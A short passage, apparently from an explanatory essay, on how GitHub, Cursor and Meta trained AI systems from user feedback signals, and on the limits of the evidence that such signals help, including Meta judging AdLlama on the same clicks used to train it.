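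Better signals narrowed the gap in some cases. GitHub improved on the acceptance rate by counting what programmers keep, and Cursor used complaints as well as surviving edits. None of these cases fairly tests the related claim that picks are better than no feedback at all. Meta's chatbot scored best on helpfulness when training ignored hearts, but that version had already learned from expert annotators, whose judgements are more careful picks. AdLlama beat a model that had learned only by imitation, but Meta compared the two on clicks, the same signal it had used to train AdLlama.
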